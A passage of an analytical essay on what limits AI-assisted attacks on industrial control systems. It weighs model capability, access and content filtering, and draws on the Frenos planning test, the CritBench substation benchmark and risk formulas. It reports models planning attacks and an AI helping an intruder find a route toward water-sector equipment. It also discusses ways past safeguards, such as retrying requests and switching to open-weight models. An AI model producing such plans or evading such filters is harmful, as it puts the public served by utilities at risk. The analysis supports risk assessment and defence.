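# What limits AI-assisted attacks on industrial systems: model capability, access and content filtering

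## Industrial control systems, AI agents and content filters

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the controllers, operator screens and networks that run one industrial process, such as treating drinking water or refining oil. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), which includes all computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Information technology (IT), by contrast, refers to the office computers that store and move data. An attacker who breaks into an office network can usually steal files, lock them or commit fraud, while one who breaks into OT may be able to overflow a tank, ruin a batch of chemicals or cut off a town's electricity.

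AI models can now write software and operate computers, which has raised the worry that they could help people attack industrial systems. Whether they could depends partly on the models and the restrictions developers place on them, and partly on how industrial equipment works.

### One signal around a water tank

In an imaginary water system, a pump fills a tank from a well, and the tank supplies a small town. The system's parts are the standard ones for control loops. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) reference text on the subject, describes them in general terms.

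A sensor on a water tank measures the water level, say 2.9 metres, and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC holds a program and target values called set points. If the program is set to start the pump below 3 metres and stop it at 4.5, the PLC sends a start command to the pump's motor. The motor is an actuator, a device such as a valve, breaker or switch through which a controller acts on the physical world. Water flows in, the level rises, and the sensor sends a new reading.

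The PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program on them and sends out new commands. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study that set AI agents to work on real controllers, calls each pass a scan. Control loops take from milliseconds to minutes to complete a cycle. Engineers call this loop closed because the pump changes the level and the level governs the pump. In an open loop the pump would follow a fixed setting whatever the level, and in manual mode a person would run it. Because the PLC keeps repeating its scan, an attacker's false command to the pump may last only until the program computes and sends its own.

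Staff monitor the loop through an operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), which displays the water level and lets them change the set points. A separate computer, the engineering workstation, loads new programs into the PLC. The HMI displays the value it receives over the control network, which normally matches the actual water level but may not. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece from October 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which a compromised workstation changes a controller setting while the operator's display still shows a normal process.

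A utility with dozens of tanks also has a control centre, which collects readings from every site at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send back new set points. The PLC at each tank keeps the local loop running. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). Staff can often connect to the sites remotely to diagnose and repair faults.

The last part is the safety system, which is there in case the others fail. It brings a process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. On the tank, it might be just a float switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically have a more elaborate version, called a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic unit and valves or breakers. According to Stouffer and colleagues, this system is often independent of the ordinary controller,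 so it keeps working if the controller has a fault. Engineers used to keep the two physically apart, with no network link between them. Some modern designs let them exchange data, and some vendors sell both functions in a single device, so their independence has to be checked at each plant.

### How OT differs from office IT

An ordinary IT component lasts three to five years. Stouffer and colleagues put the figure for operational technology (OT) at 10 to 15 years, and a whole system can stay in service for more than 20. A plant may therefore depend on hardware whose vendor stopped issuing security updates long ago. When an update is available, the plant has to test it thoroughly and schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. A water plant, for example, may be unable to restart a machine while it is supplying a town. Many controllers also have too little memory and computing power to run security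 software, so the plant can't always add it later.

Many older industrial protocols, the agreed formats in which machines exchange messages, were designed for reliability and uptime and do not authenticate the sender. A PLC that receives a well-formed command over such a protocol cannot check where it came from. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on why this problem persists, based on interviews with operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Guides OT Operators to Ease Security Costs, Complexity*, CISA said the problem affects "many" owners and operators but gave no figure.

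Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but operators have been slow to adopt them. *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026), Help Net Security's account of the guidance, attributes this to cost and a misunderstanding. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did, sometimes with licence fees on top. Many operators also believed that security meant encrypting all their traffic, which would make faults harder to trace. However, messages can be signed without being encrypted, and a signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Until operators adopt signing, an intruder who has reached the control network may be able to issue commands without a password.

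The two fields also rank their goals differently. Office security programmes usually put confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has tampered with the data), then availability (the system is running). For OT, Stouffer and colleagues put safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. An office that suspects an intruder can lock every account and restore access later. Eurasia Review points out that a furnace or a pump cannot always stop safely while the network team restores logins. An operator facing an emergency must also be able to reach the controls at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* covers US agencies' April 2026 guide to "zero trust", a style of security that repeatedly verifies every connection. It reports the agencies' view that office IT methods cannot be applied directly to OT because of old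 equipment, limited visibility and strict availability requirements.

For a long time, isolation made up for much of this. Early OT ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols and had little or no connection to anything outside the plant. Operators have since adopted standard computers, operating systems and network equipment, and have connected plants to company networks so that managers can follow production and engineers can work remotely. They often kept the old protocols. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January, partly to address changes in the threats, and a new draft followed on September 21.

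### Two stages of an industrial attack

Getting into an industrial system with weak authentication may not be enough for an attack to succeed. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), the most widely used description of industrial attacks, adapts a model that analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin devised in 2011 for intrusions into office networks. A "kill chain", originally a military term, is the series of steps an attacker must complete, each of which gives the defender a chance to interrupt. The paper argues that a serious attack on a physical process requires two kill chains in sequence.

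Stage 1 resembles espionage, and an office security team would call it a breach. The attackers get into a network, establish a way to stay there, and collect information about the control system and the people who run it. Much of this information may be on the company's ordinary business network.

In Stage 2, the attackers develop an attack for the particular process they have studied, test it on similar or identical equipment if they want a reliable result, and then deliver it. Assante and Lee separate this stage because engineers shape every control system around its own process, so general computer knowledge is of limited use to an attacker. To attack the town's tank, someone would need to understand how the PLC controls the pump and how the float switch responds to a rising level. Attacking a chemical plant would require understanding much more. Months or years can pass between the stages,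 and the defenders may notice nothing because the attackers do this work on their own premises.

Havex and Stuxnet illustrate the division between the two stages. Havex was malicious software that collected data on industrial networks from thousands of sites over at least three years. Assante and Lee knew of no follow-up, so they classed it as a generally successful Stage 1 with no documented Stage 2. Stuxnet, which researchers mostly observed in 2010, went through both stages. Its makers appear to have spent years gathering data on the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and then delivered a version that made the plant's centrifuges destroy themselves. Investigators believed the attackers by then knew the control system at least as well as the plant's staff did.

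Assante and Lee list the main exceptions to this account. An attacker can skip Stage 1 if a plant has connected control equipment directly to the internet, or if the relevant information has already leaked from a supplier. Stage 1 can also cause harm by accident, because probing an industrial network may disrupt communications or make components fail. The demands of Stage 2 vary with the attacker's aim. Assante and Lee sort the possible effects into loss, denial and manipulation of the operators' view, of control or of the safety functions. Knocking a system out is much easier than steering a process to a chosen result, which reliable physical destruction requires.

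They wrote the model to help defenders and based it on a handful of cases for which they say forensic evidence is sparse. It is better to treat it as a way to classify attacks than as a rule that all attacks follow. It is still useful for deciding where to look for the effect of AI, because the stages require different knowledge. Stage 1 is mostly ordinary computer intrusion, while Stage 2 is closer to process engineering. Zhou and colleagues note that existing tests of AI agents have concentrated on digital tasks or on single steps of work with PLCs.

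### What an AI agent is

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. As a chatbot, it can explain how a PLC works, but a person has to apply the explanation to the equipment. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, taking actions and reading the results with little human guidance.

Zhou and colleagues describe an agent as a model and the ordinary software around it, called the runner. The runner gives the model its instructions, a set of tools and the history of the task so far. In each turn the model chooses one action. The runner checks the action, carries it out and returns the result, which joins the history and informs the next choice. If a technician asks an agent why the town's pump starts too often, the model might first retrieve the pump's log and find forty starts in a day, then retrieve the set points and find that the start and stop levels are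 only centimetres apart. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches the turn limit.

This resembles the PLC's own loop of reading, computing and acting, except that a PLC follows a program written in advance, while the agent chooses each action as it goes. The agent can also lose track of what its actions did, because a model can take in only so much text at once and a tank responds slowly, so the effect of an action may show up many turns later. Zhou's team had to build software that compresses the older history while keeping its order, so that the model could still connect an early action with a late result.

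What an agent can affect depends on its tools and connections. An agent that summarises maintenance reports and one that can write values to a controller may run on the same model, so calling a system an "agent" is not enough to establish how dangerous it is.

### Four safeguards against misuse

Companies that offer models over the internet use several safeguards against harmful use. These safeguards work in different ways, although people tend to call them all "filters" in public discussion.

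In refusal training, the developer trains a model before release to decline certain requests, so the tendency to refuse is part of the model itself. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives stealing credentials as an example of what the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse.

Classifiers are separate programs that examine requests and answers while the model is in use and estimate whether they are harmful. The developer can then block the exchange or divert it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that, for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reroutes affected requests to a fallback model. Some newer classifiers also examine the model's internal activity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI added these for GPT-5.6.

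Restricted access depends on who is asking. A developer may reserve its strongest model, or a more permissive version of it, for customers it has vetted. OpenAI, for example, runs an invite-only programme for security researchers, and in September 2026 it limited the release of its Astra model because of concerns about hacking (Fortune, 2026). One reason for this approach is that refusals also affect defenders, since a request to find and patch a weakness can look much like preparation for an attack.

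Monitoring with account bans works mostly after the fact. The developer reviews past use for signs of abuse and closes the accounts responsible. OpenAI calls this layer "offline detection and threat disruption" for Astra and lists it alongside refusals and classifiers.

Only refusal training and classifiers count as content filtering here, because only they determine whether a particular piece of help reaches the person who asked for it. A person whom the developer never admitted to its strongest model is limited by restricted access and may never have encountered a filter. Closing an account after a month of undetected use comes too late to block the help its owner has already received. These safeguards overlap in practice. OpenAI at first applied some of its checks to whole accounts, and users who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex this way could regain it by joining the programme for trusted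 users. The company has said it plans to check individual requests instead in most cases.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer then has no accounts to close and no way to enforce a filter.

A report that an AI-assisted attack caused no physical damage does not establish why. If someone uses an agent to attack a town's water supply and the tank never overflows, the model may have refused, a classifier may have cut it off, or it may have tried and lacked the skill. It may never have found a route to the PLC, or it may have found one and sent a command that the next scan replaced. A float switch may have cut the power, or an operator may have noticed the level and driven out to the site. The attacker may also have wanted only information, as the people behind Havex apparently did.

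## Describing an attack, planning one and enabling one

Press reports often say that an AI model can "attack" a water plant or a power grid. The model may have explained how an attack works, written a plan for a particular plant, or sent commands to equipment. These are different abilities, and a model could have all of them without changing what any real attacker can do.

### Four levels of help

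Describing an attack means explaining how a type of attack works, or how a past attack happened, without tailoring the explanation to a particular target. One example is a model's explanation of why a false water-level reading could make a pump overfill a tank.

Planning an attack means choosing and ordering the steps needed to reach a goal in a particular system. A plan against the town's water tank has to fit that tank's network, PLC and float switch, so it can fail in ways that a description can't, for example by leaving out a step or relying on a password the attacker doesn't have.

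Carrying out steps requires an agent that can act on a real or simulated system and respond to the results. If a device rejects a command or returns nothing, the agent has to notice and try something else. People can share this work with the agent. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude model to help exploit a flaw in a PLC, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that significant hurdles remain before a model could do this without human guidance.

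Enabling an attack means giving an attacker help without which they would probably have failed or not tried. A tester can observe a model describing, planning or carrying out steps in a laboratory, without an attacker. Whether the model's help enables an attack also depends on who receives it and what else they have, so enabling isn't simply a harder task than the others. One paragraph of description could enable someone who lacked only that information, while an agent could carry out a dozen steps without enabling someone who would otherwise have done them by hand.

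### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the other means available to them. If p₀ is an attacker's chance of success without the model and p₁ is their chance with it, the uplift in their chance of success is p₁ − p₀. The value of p₀ accounts for the possibility that the attacker would never try without the model.

Whether the model enabled an attack is a separate question, and it applies to attacks that succeed. Here p₁ is the probability that an attack succeeds with the model's help, and p₀ is the probability that it succeeds without it. If the model's help never makes an attack go worse, the share of successful attacks that would have failed without it is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. This share is more than one half whenever p₁ is more than twice p₀, and "probably" in the definition can be read as "more than one half".

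A model can enable a novice while giving an expert more uplift. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model raises an expert's chance of success from 40% to 60% and a novice's from 1% to 5%. The expert's uplift is 20 percentage points, but two out of three of the expert's successes would have happened without the model. The novice's uplift is only 4 points, but four out of five of the novice's successes depend on the model. Which is worse for the public depends on how many people of each kind there are. Ten such experts would produce two extra successful attacks between them, and a thousand such novices would produce forty.

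The phrase "other means at hand" is important because those means include search engines, vendors' manuals, colleagues and other AI models. Suppose someone gets help from a commercial model that an open-weight model could also have given them. AI enabled this person if we compare their situation with a world without AI, but the commercial model did not if we compare it with everything else they could have used. The first comparison is the right one for judging how much danger AI adds overall, and the second for judging what one developer would prevent by refusing.

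The definition of enabling also covers attackers who would not otherwise have tried. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that during an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations, an AI model identified a water-sector management interface as a route towards industrial equipment. If the intruder would not have looked for such a route without the model, the model enabled the attempt, even though investigators found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

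Nobody can observe p₀ directly in a real case, because the attacker had the model. Estimating it takes trials in which some people work without a model, and these trials are slower and more expensive than testing a model alone.

### Four hard cases

If a student asks a model how Stuxnet destroyed the centrifuges at Natanz and receives an accurate, textbook-style account, the model is describing an attack. The account enables almost nobody to carry one out, because Assante and Lee and many others have published similar accounts that anyone can read, and because Stuxnet's design fitted only one plant. The account could give somebody the idea of attacking a plant, but a newspaper article could do the same.

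Suppose a model writes a plan to attack the town's water tank. The plan is correct in every detail, but it starts from the utility's engineering workstation, which nobody outside the utility can reach. The model has planned an attack but has not yet enabled anyone to carry it out. If an attacker later gets into the workstation through a careless contractor, the same plan could supply what they were missing. The plan is also more useful if it states that it requires the workstation, because the attacker then knows what access to look for. If that assumption is left unstated, the attacker may discover it only when the attack fails.

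In another case, a control engineer with ten years' experience wants to attack a plant and asks for a summary of the public manuals for its controllers. The summary provides uplift by saving an hour, but it doesn't enable the attack, because the engineer would otherwise have read the manuals. Much of the reported help to experts is of this kind. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than they would otherwise have needed. Help Net Security reports that in the consultancy Booz Allen's tests on real controllers, the models also changed the speed of the work more than the methods.

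Saving an attacker time can also enable an attack, though. An intruder who expects to lose access within the hour may succeed only because the summary arrived in a minute. Saving an hour at each of 200 sites adds up to 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work, which might decide whether a small group attempts a broad campaign.

In the last case, a novice who could not have found the right manuals or followed them gets the same summary. The model may have given them something they could not have got otherwise. But they still need access to the equipment and an understanding of the process, and they can't easily check the summary for mistakes. If they fail anyway, the model helped them without enabling an attack. It is most likely to enable an attack when the novice lacks only what the model provides.

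The ZionSiphon malware, which targeted Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, shows why help with an attack matters more if it supplies a part the attacker is missing. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises an analysis of it by the security company Darktrace. The component that spreads the malware on USB drives worked, but the function meant to do the damage was unfinished, and an error in the target check made the malware delete itself before getting that far. Help with spreading would have given the malware's author very little, while help with the industrial part might have enabled an attack if it also covered the faulty check and the details of a real plant.

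The novice and the engineer sent the same request and got the same answer, so a developer who looks only at the text cannot tell the two cases apart. Refusing both would also hurt defenders. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says firms must weigh the benefits their models bring to defenders.

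Watching what people do with a model over time doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that the number of techniques has become a poor guide to skill, because a model can now perform technical work for someone who doesn't understand it.

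About two thirds of these accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for the more demanding task of moving deeper into a network they had already entered. Anthropic thinks that AI is making such later work available to less sophisticated attackers. That would be uplift, and perhaps enabling, but all the account holders had a model, so there is no direct evidence of what they would have managed without one. The accounts also concern computer intrusion in general rather than attacks on industrial systems specifically, and Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail to assess them.

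### Planning in the Frenos study

In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published a test of how well ten AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reported it for the news site Axios on October 21 in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, and several other outlets drew on that article.

Frenos gave each model information about a target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and a goal. The model had to use these to plan a sequence of steps, and the researchers then used a simulation to check whether the plan would have reached the goal. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, the most detailed press account, says the ten models were six frontier models (the most advanced general models) and four open-weight models, two American and two foreign.

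According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the company counted 16,980 tests, of which 13,884 were individual decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan and 576 were simulated runs. The headline result concerns the attempts at a complete plan, about 15% of the total. Three models produced workable plans in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of their attempts.

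Press accounts disagree about a second set of figures, from 17.9% to 31.9%, which are most likely the scores of three other frontier models on the same measure. Key4biz lists scores for all six frontier models, with 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% belonging to the three below the leaders. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) also attributes the figures to three frontier models separate from the top three. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* instead calls them the "full" success rates of the three most advanced models, which makes it sound as if the leaders fell from 90% to below a third on a stricter measure.

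A modest difference in reliability per decision could produce the gap between about 90% and about 20%. Suppose a plan takes ten decisions, errors are independent, and any error ruins the plan. A model that gets each decision right 99% of the time completes about 90% of its plans (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A model that is right 90% of the time completes about 35% (0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and one that is right 85% of the time completes about 20%. The ten decisions are my illustration, not Frenos's figure, but small differences compound in roughly this way in any task made of dependent steps.

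Frenos also distinguished between two scores, coverage and consistency. Coverage is the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once, and consistency is the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on each of ten routes has a coverage of 100% and a consistency of 10%. Coverage may be enough for an expert who can recognise a good plan and discard the nine failures. A novice needs consistency because they have no simulator to pick out the plan that works.

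The mistakes Frenos found also hinder novices more than experts. Models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed privileges they did not have. Key4biz notes that a competent person supervising the model could catch and correct such errors. A flawed plan is therefore better evidence that models help experts than that they enable novices.

Of Assante and Lee's two stages, Frenos gave the models the results of Stage 1 and tested them on part of Stage 2. The models did not have to find a target, break into it or act on real equipment. A simulation contains only the protections its makers put in, so a plan that succeeds there could still fail at a plant with a float switch the researchers never modelled. The study does suggest that an attacker who already has access and good information could get a workable plan from some current models. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders cannot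 check the results by repeating the test on the same ones.

### Safeguards as an explanation for the gap

Open-weight models did worse than the leading commercial ones in the Frenos test. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2% and the best American one scored 5.2%. Yeni Şafak presents this disparity as a sign of "significant gaps in security safeguards" between types of model.

Open-weight models usually have weaker safeguards, because their developers cannot enforce them. If safeguards had determined the scores, these models should have produced more attack plans than the commercial ones, but they produced fewer.

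Capability is a simpler explanation. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a recent open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. A model a few months behind can make somewhat less reliable decisions, and over a long plan the errors can add up to a much lower score.

Differences in capability may not fully explain the scores. Three frontier models scored below the best open-weight one, possibly because they were worse at this kind of planning or because they refused. If Frenos counted refusals as failed plans, safeguards may have lowered some of the commercial scores. They may also have lowered the American open-weight model's 5.2%, because refusal training stays in a downloaded model until somebody removes it. Key4biz, Infobae and Yeni Şafak do not report how Frenos counted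 refusals or whether the commercial models ran with their usual classifiers.

The three leading models produced plans in about nine out of ten attempts, despite whatever safeguards were active. They might have responded differently to a stranger asking about a real water plant, so the results support only a narrow conclusion about filtering.

### Carrying out steps in CritBench

According to Infobae, Frenos's chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, said the company had used a fairly simple set-up and that tools giving the models more context and feedback could have raised their scores. Frenos did not test this, but *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, had already measured something close to it, on actions as well as plans.

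CritBench is a set of 81 tasks about digital substations. A substation changes the voltage of electricity and switches circuits on and off, and in a digital one the protective devices exchange measurements and commands over a network. In 30 tasks, an agent reads configuration files, for example to count the devices of a certain type. In another 30, it analyzes recordings of network traffic, for example to find a device with an unusual setting. In the remaining 21, it queries or alters a live emulated substation device, for example by switching a circuit breaker. To score attempts to alter the device, the evaluation software checks the device's internal state rather than relying on the agent's claim of success. Some tasks give partial credit.

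Keppler and colleagues ran five models under two conditions. In the baseline, the agents worked almost entirely through a general command line. In the other, they also had CritLayer, a set of ready-made functions that communicate with substation equipment and return structured results. The percentages below are success rates.

| Task and condition | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5 | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
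|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files, baseline | 95.7 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 46.7 |
| Configuration files, with tools | 94.7 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 79.1 |
| Recorded traffic, baseline | 85.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| Recorded traffic, with tools | 93.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| Live system, baseline | 60.1 | 25.5 | 31.2 | 48.3 | 39.9 |
| Live system, with tools | 98.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 76.6 | 57.2 |

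GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the study, could read a substation's configuration files almost perfectly but succeeded on only 60.1% of the live tasks in the baseline condition. With the specialised tools, its live score rose to 98.1%, while its score on configuration files barely changed. For this model, a lack of tools therefore accounted for most of the gap between understanding the system and acting on it.

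The other models also improved with tools, but not enough to close the gap. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, went from 25.5% to 82.4% on the live system but still did better on configuration files. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, reached only 57.2%. Keppler and colleagues describe agents that tried to change values a device only reports, lost track of where they were in a long exchange, or repeated themselves when a tool failed silently. Better tools prevent some of these mistakes, particularly guessing commands, but weak models can still misuse them.

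The paper's overall figures are inconsistent. It reports that tools raised success across all runs from 58.1% to 77.8%, but the combined scores it lists for each model average 65.3% without tools and 83.4% with them. GPT-5.1's combined score rises from 82.5% to 95.1%, yet a chart of overall accuracy puts it at 86.4%. Tools still add 18 to 20 points in both the all-run figures and the model averages. The scores by task type are the better guide to what tools changed, since they compare the same model on the same kind of work. Small differences between those scores mean little, because a single live task is worth almost five percentage points.

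These results show how well the agents carried out steps under favourable conditions. The agents were given network access to the device and, in live tasks, told which machine to work on. The device was software, with no manufacturer's firmware or physical process behind it, so "opening a breaker" meant changing a value in a program. GPT-5.1 is older than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra, and its baseline score of 60.1% probably understates what newer models can do without special tools.

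How much a model helps an attacker depends largely on where the tools come from. Keppler and colleagues built CritLayer using knowledge of substations that many attackers lack. An expert who could write such tools might manage the same tasks without a model, so the model would mainly save time. A novice given both the model and the tools could gain far more, but CritBench had no human participants, so it cannot show how much the model adds to what a person could do with the tools alone. It also did not test whether a model could build the tools, which would matter most to a novice who has nobody to write them.

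## What it means for capability or filtering to be the limit

CritBench's agents started with network access to their device, but a real attacker starts earlier. Someone who wants a model's help to overflow the town's water tank has to get that help, reach the PLC and then make the attack work. The tank won't overflow if the attacker fails at any of these steps, so deciding which one is "the limit" means comparing how much harm each prevents.

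### The chain as a product

Let N be the number of attempts in a year in which someone seeks a model's help to do physical harm to an industrial system. Let f be the share of attempts that the content filter does not stop, a the share of those in which the attacker reaches the equipment, and c the share of those in which the technical work succeeds and harm follows. The expected number of successful attacks is then

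N × f × a × c

The technical work includes everything after access, from taking control of the PLC to turning that control into a lasting physical effect (physical conversion). The value of c therefore depends on the model, the person using it and the plant's own protections.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a similar model for nine kinds of cyberattack, two of which cross from an infrastructure operator's office network into its control systems. The model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. It splits the probability of success into steps, each conditional on the one before. It has no term for filtering because they assume that attackers can use the AI's full capability, which amounts to setting f at 1. They reasoned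 that determined attackers could still get round most safeguards at the time. They note that a filter term would be one more multiplier, and that it will matter more as safeguards improve.

One way to measure a barrier is to calculate how much the expected number of successes would grow without it. Removing the filter would raise f to 1 and the expected number of successes to N × a × c, an increase by a factor of 1/f. Likewise, the number would grow by a factor of 1/a if access were no obstacle, and by 1/c if the technical work always succeeded. The main limit is the barrier with the largest factor.

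Nuclear engineers have long used this measure. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) called it "risk achievement worth" and recommended it for deciding which safety features most need to be kept reliable. They paired it with "risk reduction worth", which measures how far risk would fall if a feature worked perfectly. The second measure can't rank the barriers here, because making any one of them perfect would reduce the expected number of attacks to zero.

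### An invented example

Suppose there are 1,000 attempts in a year, with f = 0.2, a = 0.05 and c = 0.01. The filter lets 200 attempts through. Ten of those reach the equipment, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. That makes an average of 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years.

If models improve until c is 0.3 and nothing else changes, the expected number of successes rises to 3 a year. The table gives each barrier's factor in the two cases, and the expected number of successes a year if only that barrier disappeared.

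| Barrier removed | Factor, c = 0.01 | Successes a year | Factor, c = 0.3 | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Access | 20 | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| Capability | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 |

In the first case, capability is by far the largest limit and filtering the smallest. In the second, filtering is a larger limit than capability, although the filter stops the same share of attempts in both cases. Their order reverses when c passes 0.2, the value of f. Access remains a larger limit than filtering throughout.

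A factor of 100 for perfect capability is a high estimate, because a better model can't remove every protection at a plant. If a float switch with no network connection would stop four out of five otherwise successful attacks, c cannot rise above 0.2. Perfect capability would then multiply the harm in the first case by 20, the same as the factor for access.

The example also shows that the factor behind a rise in attacks need not be the main limit on further attacks. Capability accounts for the whole rise from 0.1 to 3 attacks a year, yet by the end it is the smallest of the three remaining limits. Murray and colleagues compared risk with and without AI and asked which of their four factors contributed most to the difference. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. They describe their numbers as illustrative, and for eight scenarios, including both infrastructure ones, language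 models playing the part of experts estimated AI's effect. Even with better numbers, this kind of comparison would not show which barrier is preventing further harm.

### Limits as costs

A stage of an attack can also be a limit because it takes attackers a lot of time, effort or knowledge, or because they can't easily repeat it at scale. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, calls such a stage a "bottleneck". The team looked for bottlenecks in records of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage is relative to the others.

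This meaning can give a different answer from the product. Suppose that learning how a plant's process works takes six months but succeeds nine times out of ten. Its factor is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so it hardly looks like a limit. But many potential attackers never start, and N doesn't include them. If a model cut the six months to a week, N could become several times larger while f, a and c barely changed. Rodriguez and colleagues expect AI to change the resources each stage requires and attackers to adapt. Enabling an attack includes helping someone who would not otherwise have tried, so N must be allowed to change too.

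Filtering can also work by slowing attackers down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from novices low. Hired testers try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer measures how long this takes, including time lost to account bans. The developer then adds this delay to the time an attack would take with an unfiltered model.

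If a novice needs 100 hours with an unfiltered model to reach a given chance of success, and the safeguards add another 50, the novice reaches the same chance after 150 hours. A novice who gives up after 120 hours has a lower chance, while a group prepared to spend a year is hardly affected. On this view, f depends on the attacker's patience. It is low for impatient attackers and close to 1 for patient ones, and the 0.2 in the example is an average over both.

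### Where the product misleads

US agencies have used a similar formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, to decide how to protect infrastructure from terrorism. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argued that the formula's flaws can undermine its use for allocating resources. One major reason, given in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011), is that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can gather information before choosing what to do.

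In the paper's example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, so a defender who relies on these figures expects B and protects only against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and uses A if it wouldn't. The attacker then chooses A 40% of the time, and the overall chance of success rises from 60% to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). If a successful attack could kill a million people, protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while spreading the same budget over both attacks saves 576,000.

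Attackers on industrial systems can choose their targets in the same way, so the value of a should reflect the targets they pick. A value of 0.05 might be right for a plant picked at random, but an attacker who looks only for exposed equipment will reach it far more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports a US government warning about AI-generated scripts aimed at exposed controllers.

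Attackers can also retry. If a filter lets through one request in five and each try is independent, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Real tries are not independent, since a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again. A ban may also end the attempts early. Even so, a persistent attacker's chance of getting through is still likely to be higher than the filter's pass rate for a single request.

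A person refused by one model can switch to another, but the simple formula counts all 800 blocked attempts as failures. Suppose everyone the filter stops turns to an open-weight model that is half as likely to succeed at the technical work. In the first case of the example, those 800 attempts add 0.2 successes a year to the original 0.1. Removing the filter would then raise the total from 0.3 to 0.5, which is a factor of 1.7 rather than the 5 given by the simple formula. If the open-weight model were just as good, the factor would be 1, and the filter would prevent no attacks however many requests it blocked.

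The people a filter stops may also be less skilled than those who get past it. If the 800 people stopped are half as likely to reach the equipment and half as likely to succeed once there, letting them all through would only double the number of successful attacks.

Finally, access and capability overlap, because a better model can help an attacker get in. The scripts in the US warning were used for initial access as well as later work, and Murray and colleagues' estimates put initial access among the three steps that AI helps most, although the estimates vary widely. If perfect capability also doubled a from 0.05 to 0.1, it would multiply the harm in the first case by 200. Part of the apparent limit on access would then be a limit on capability.

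### The claim in four premises

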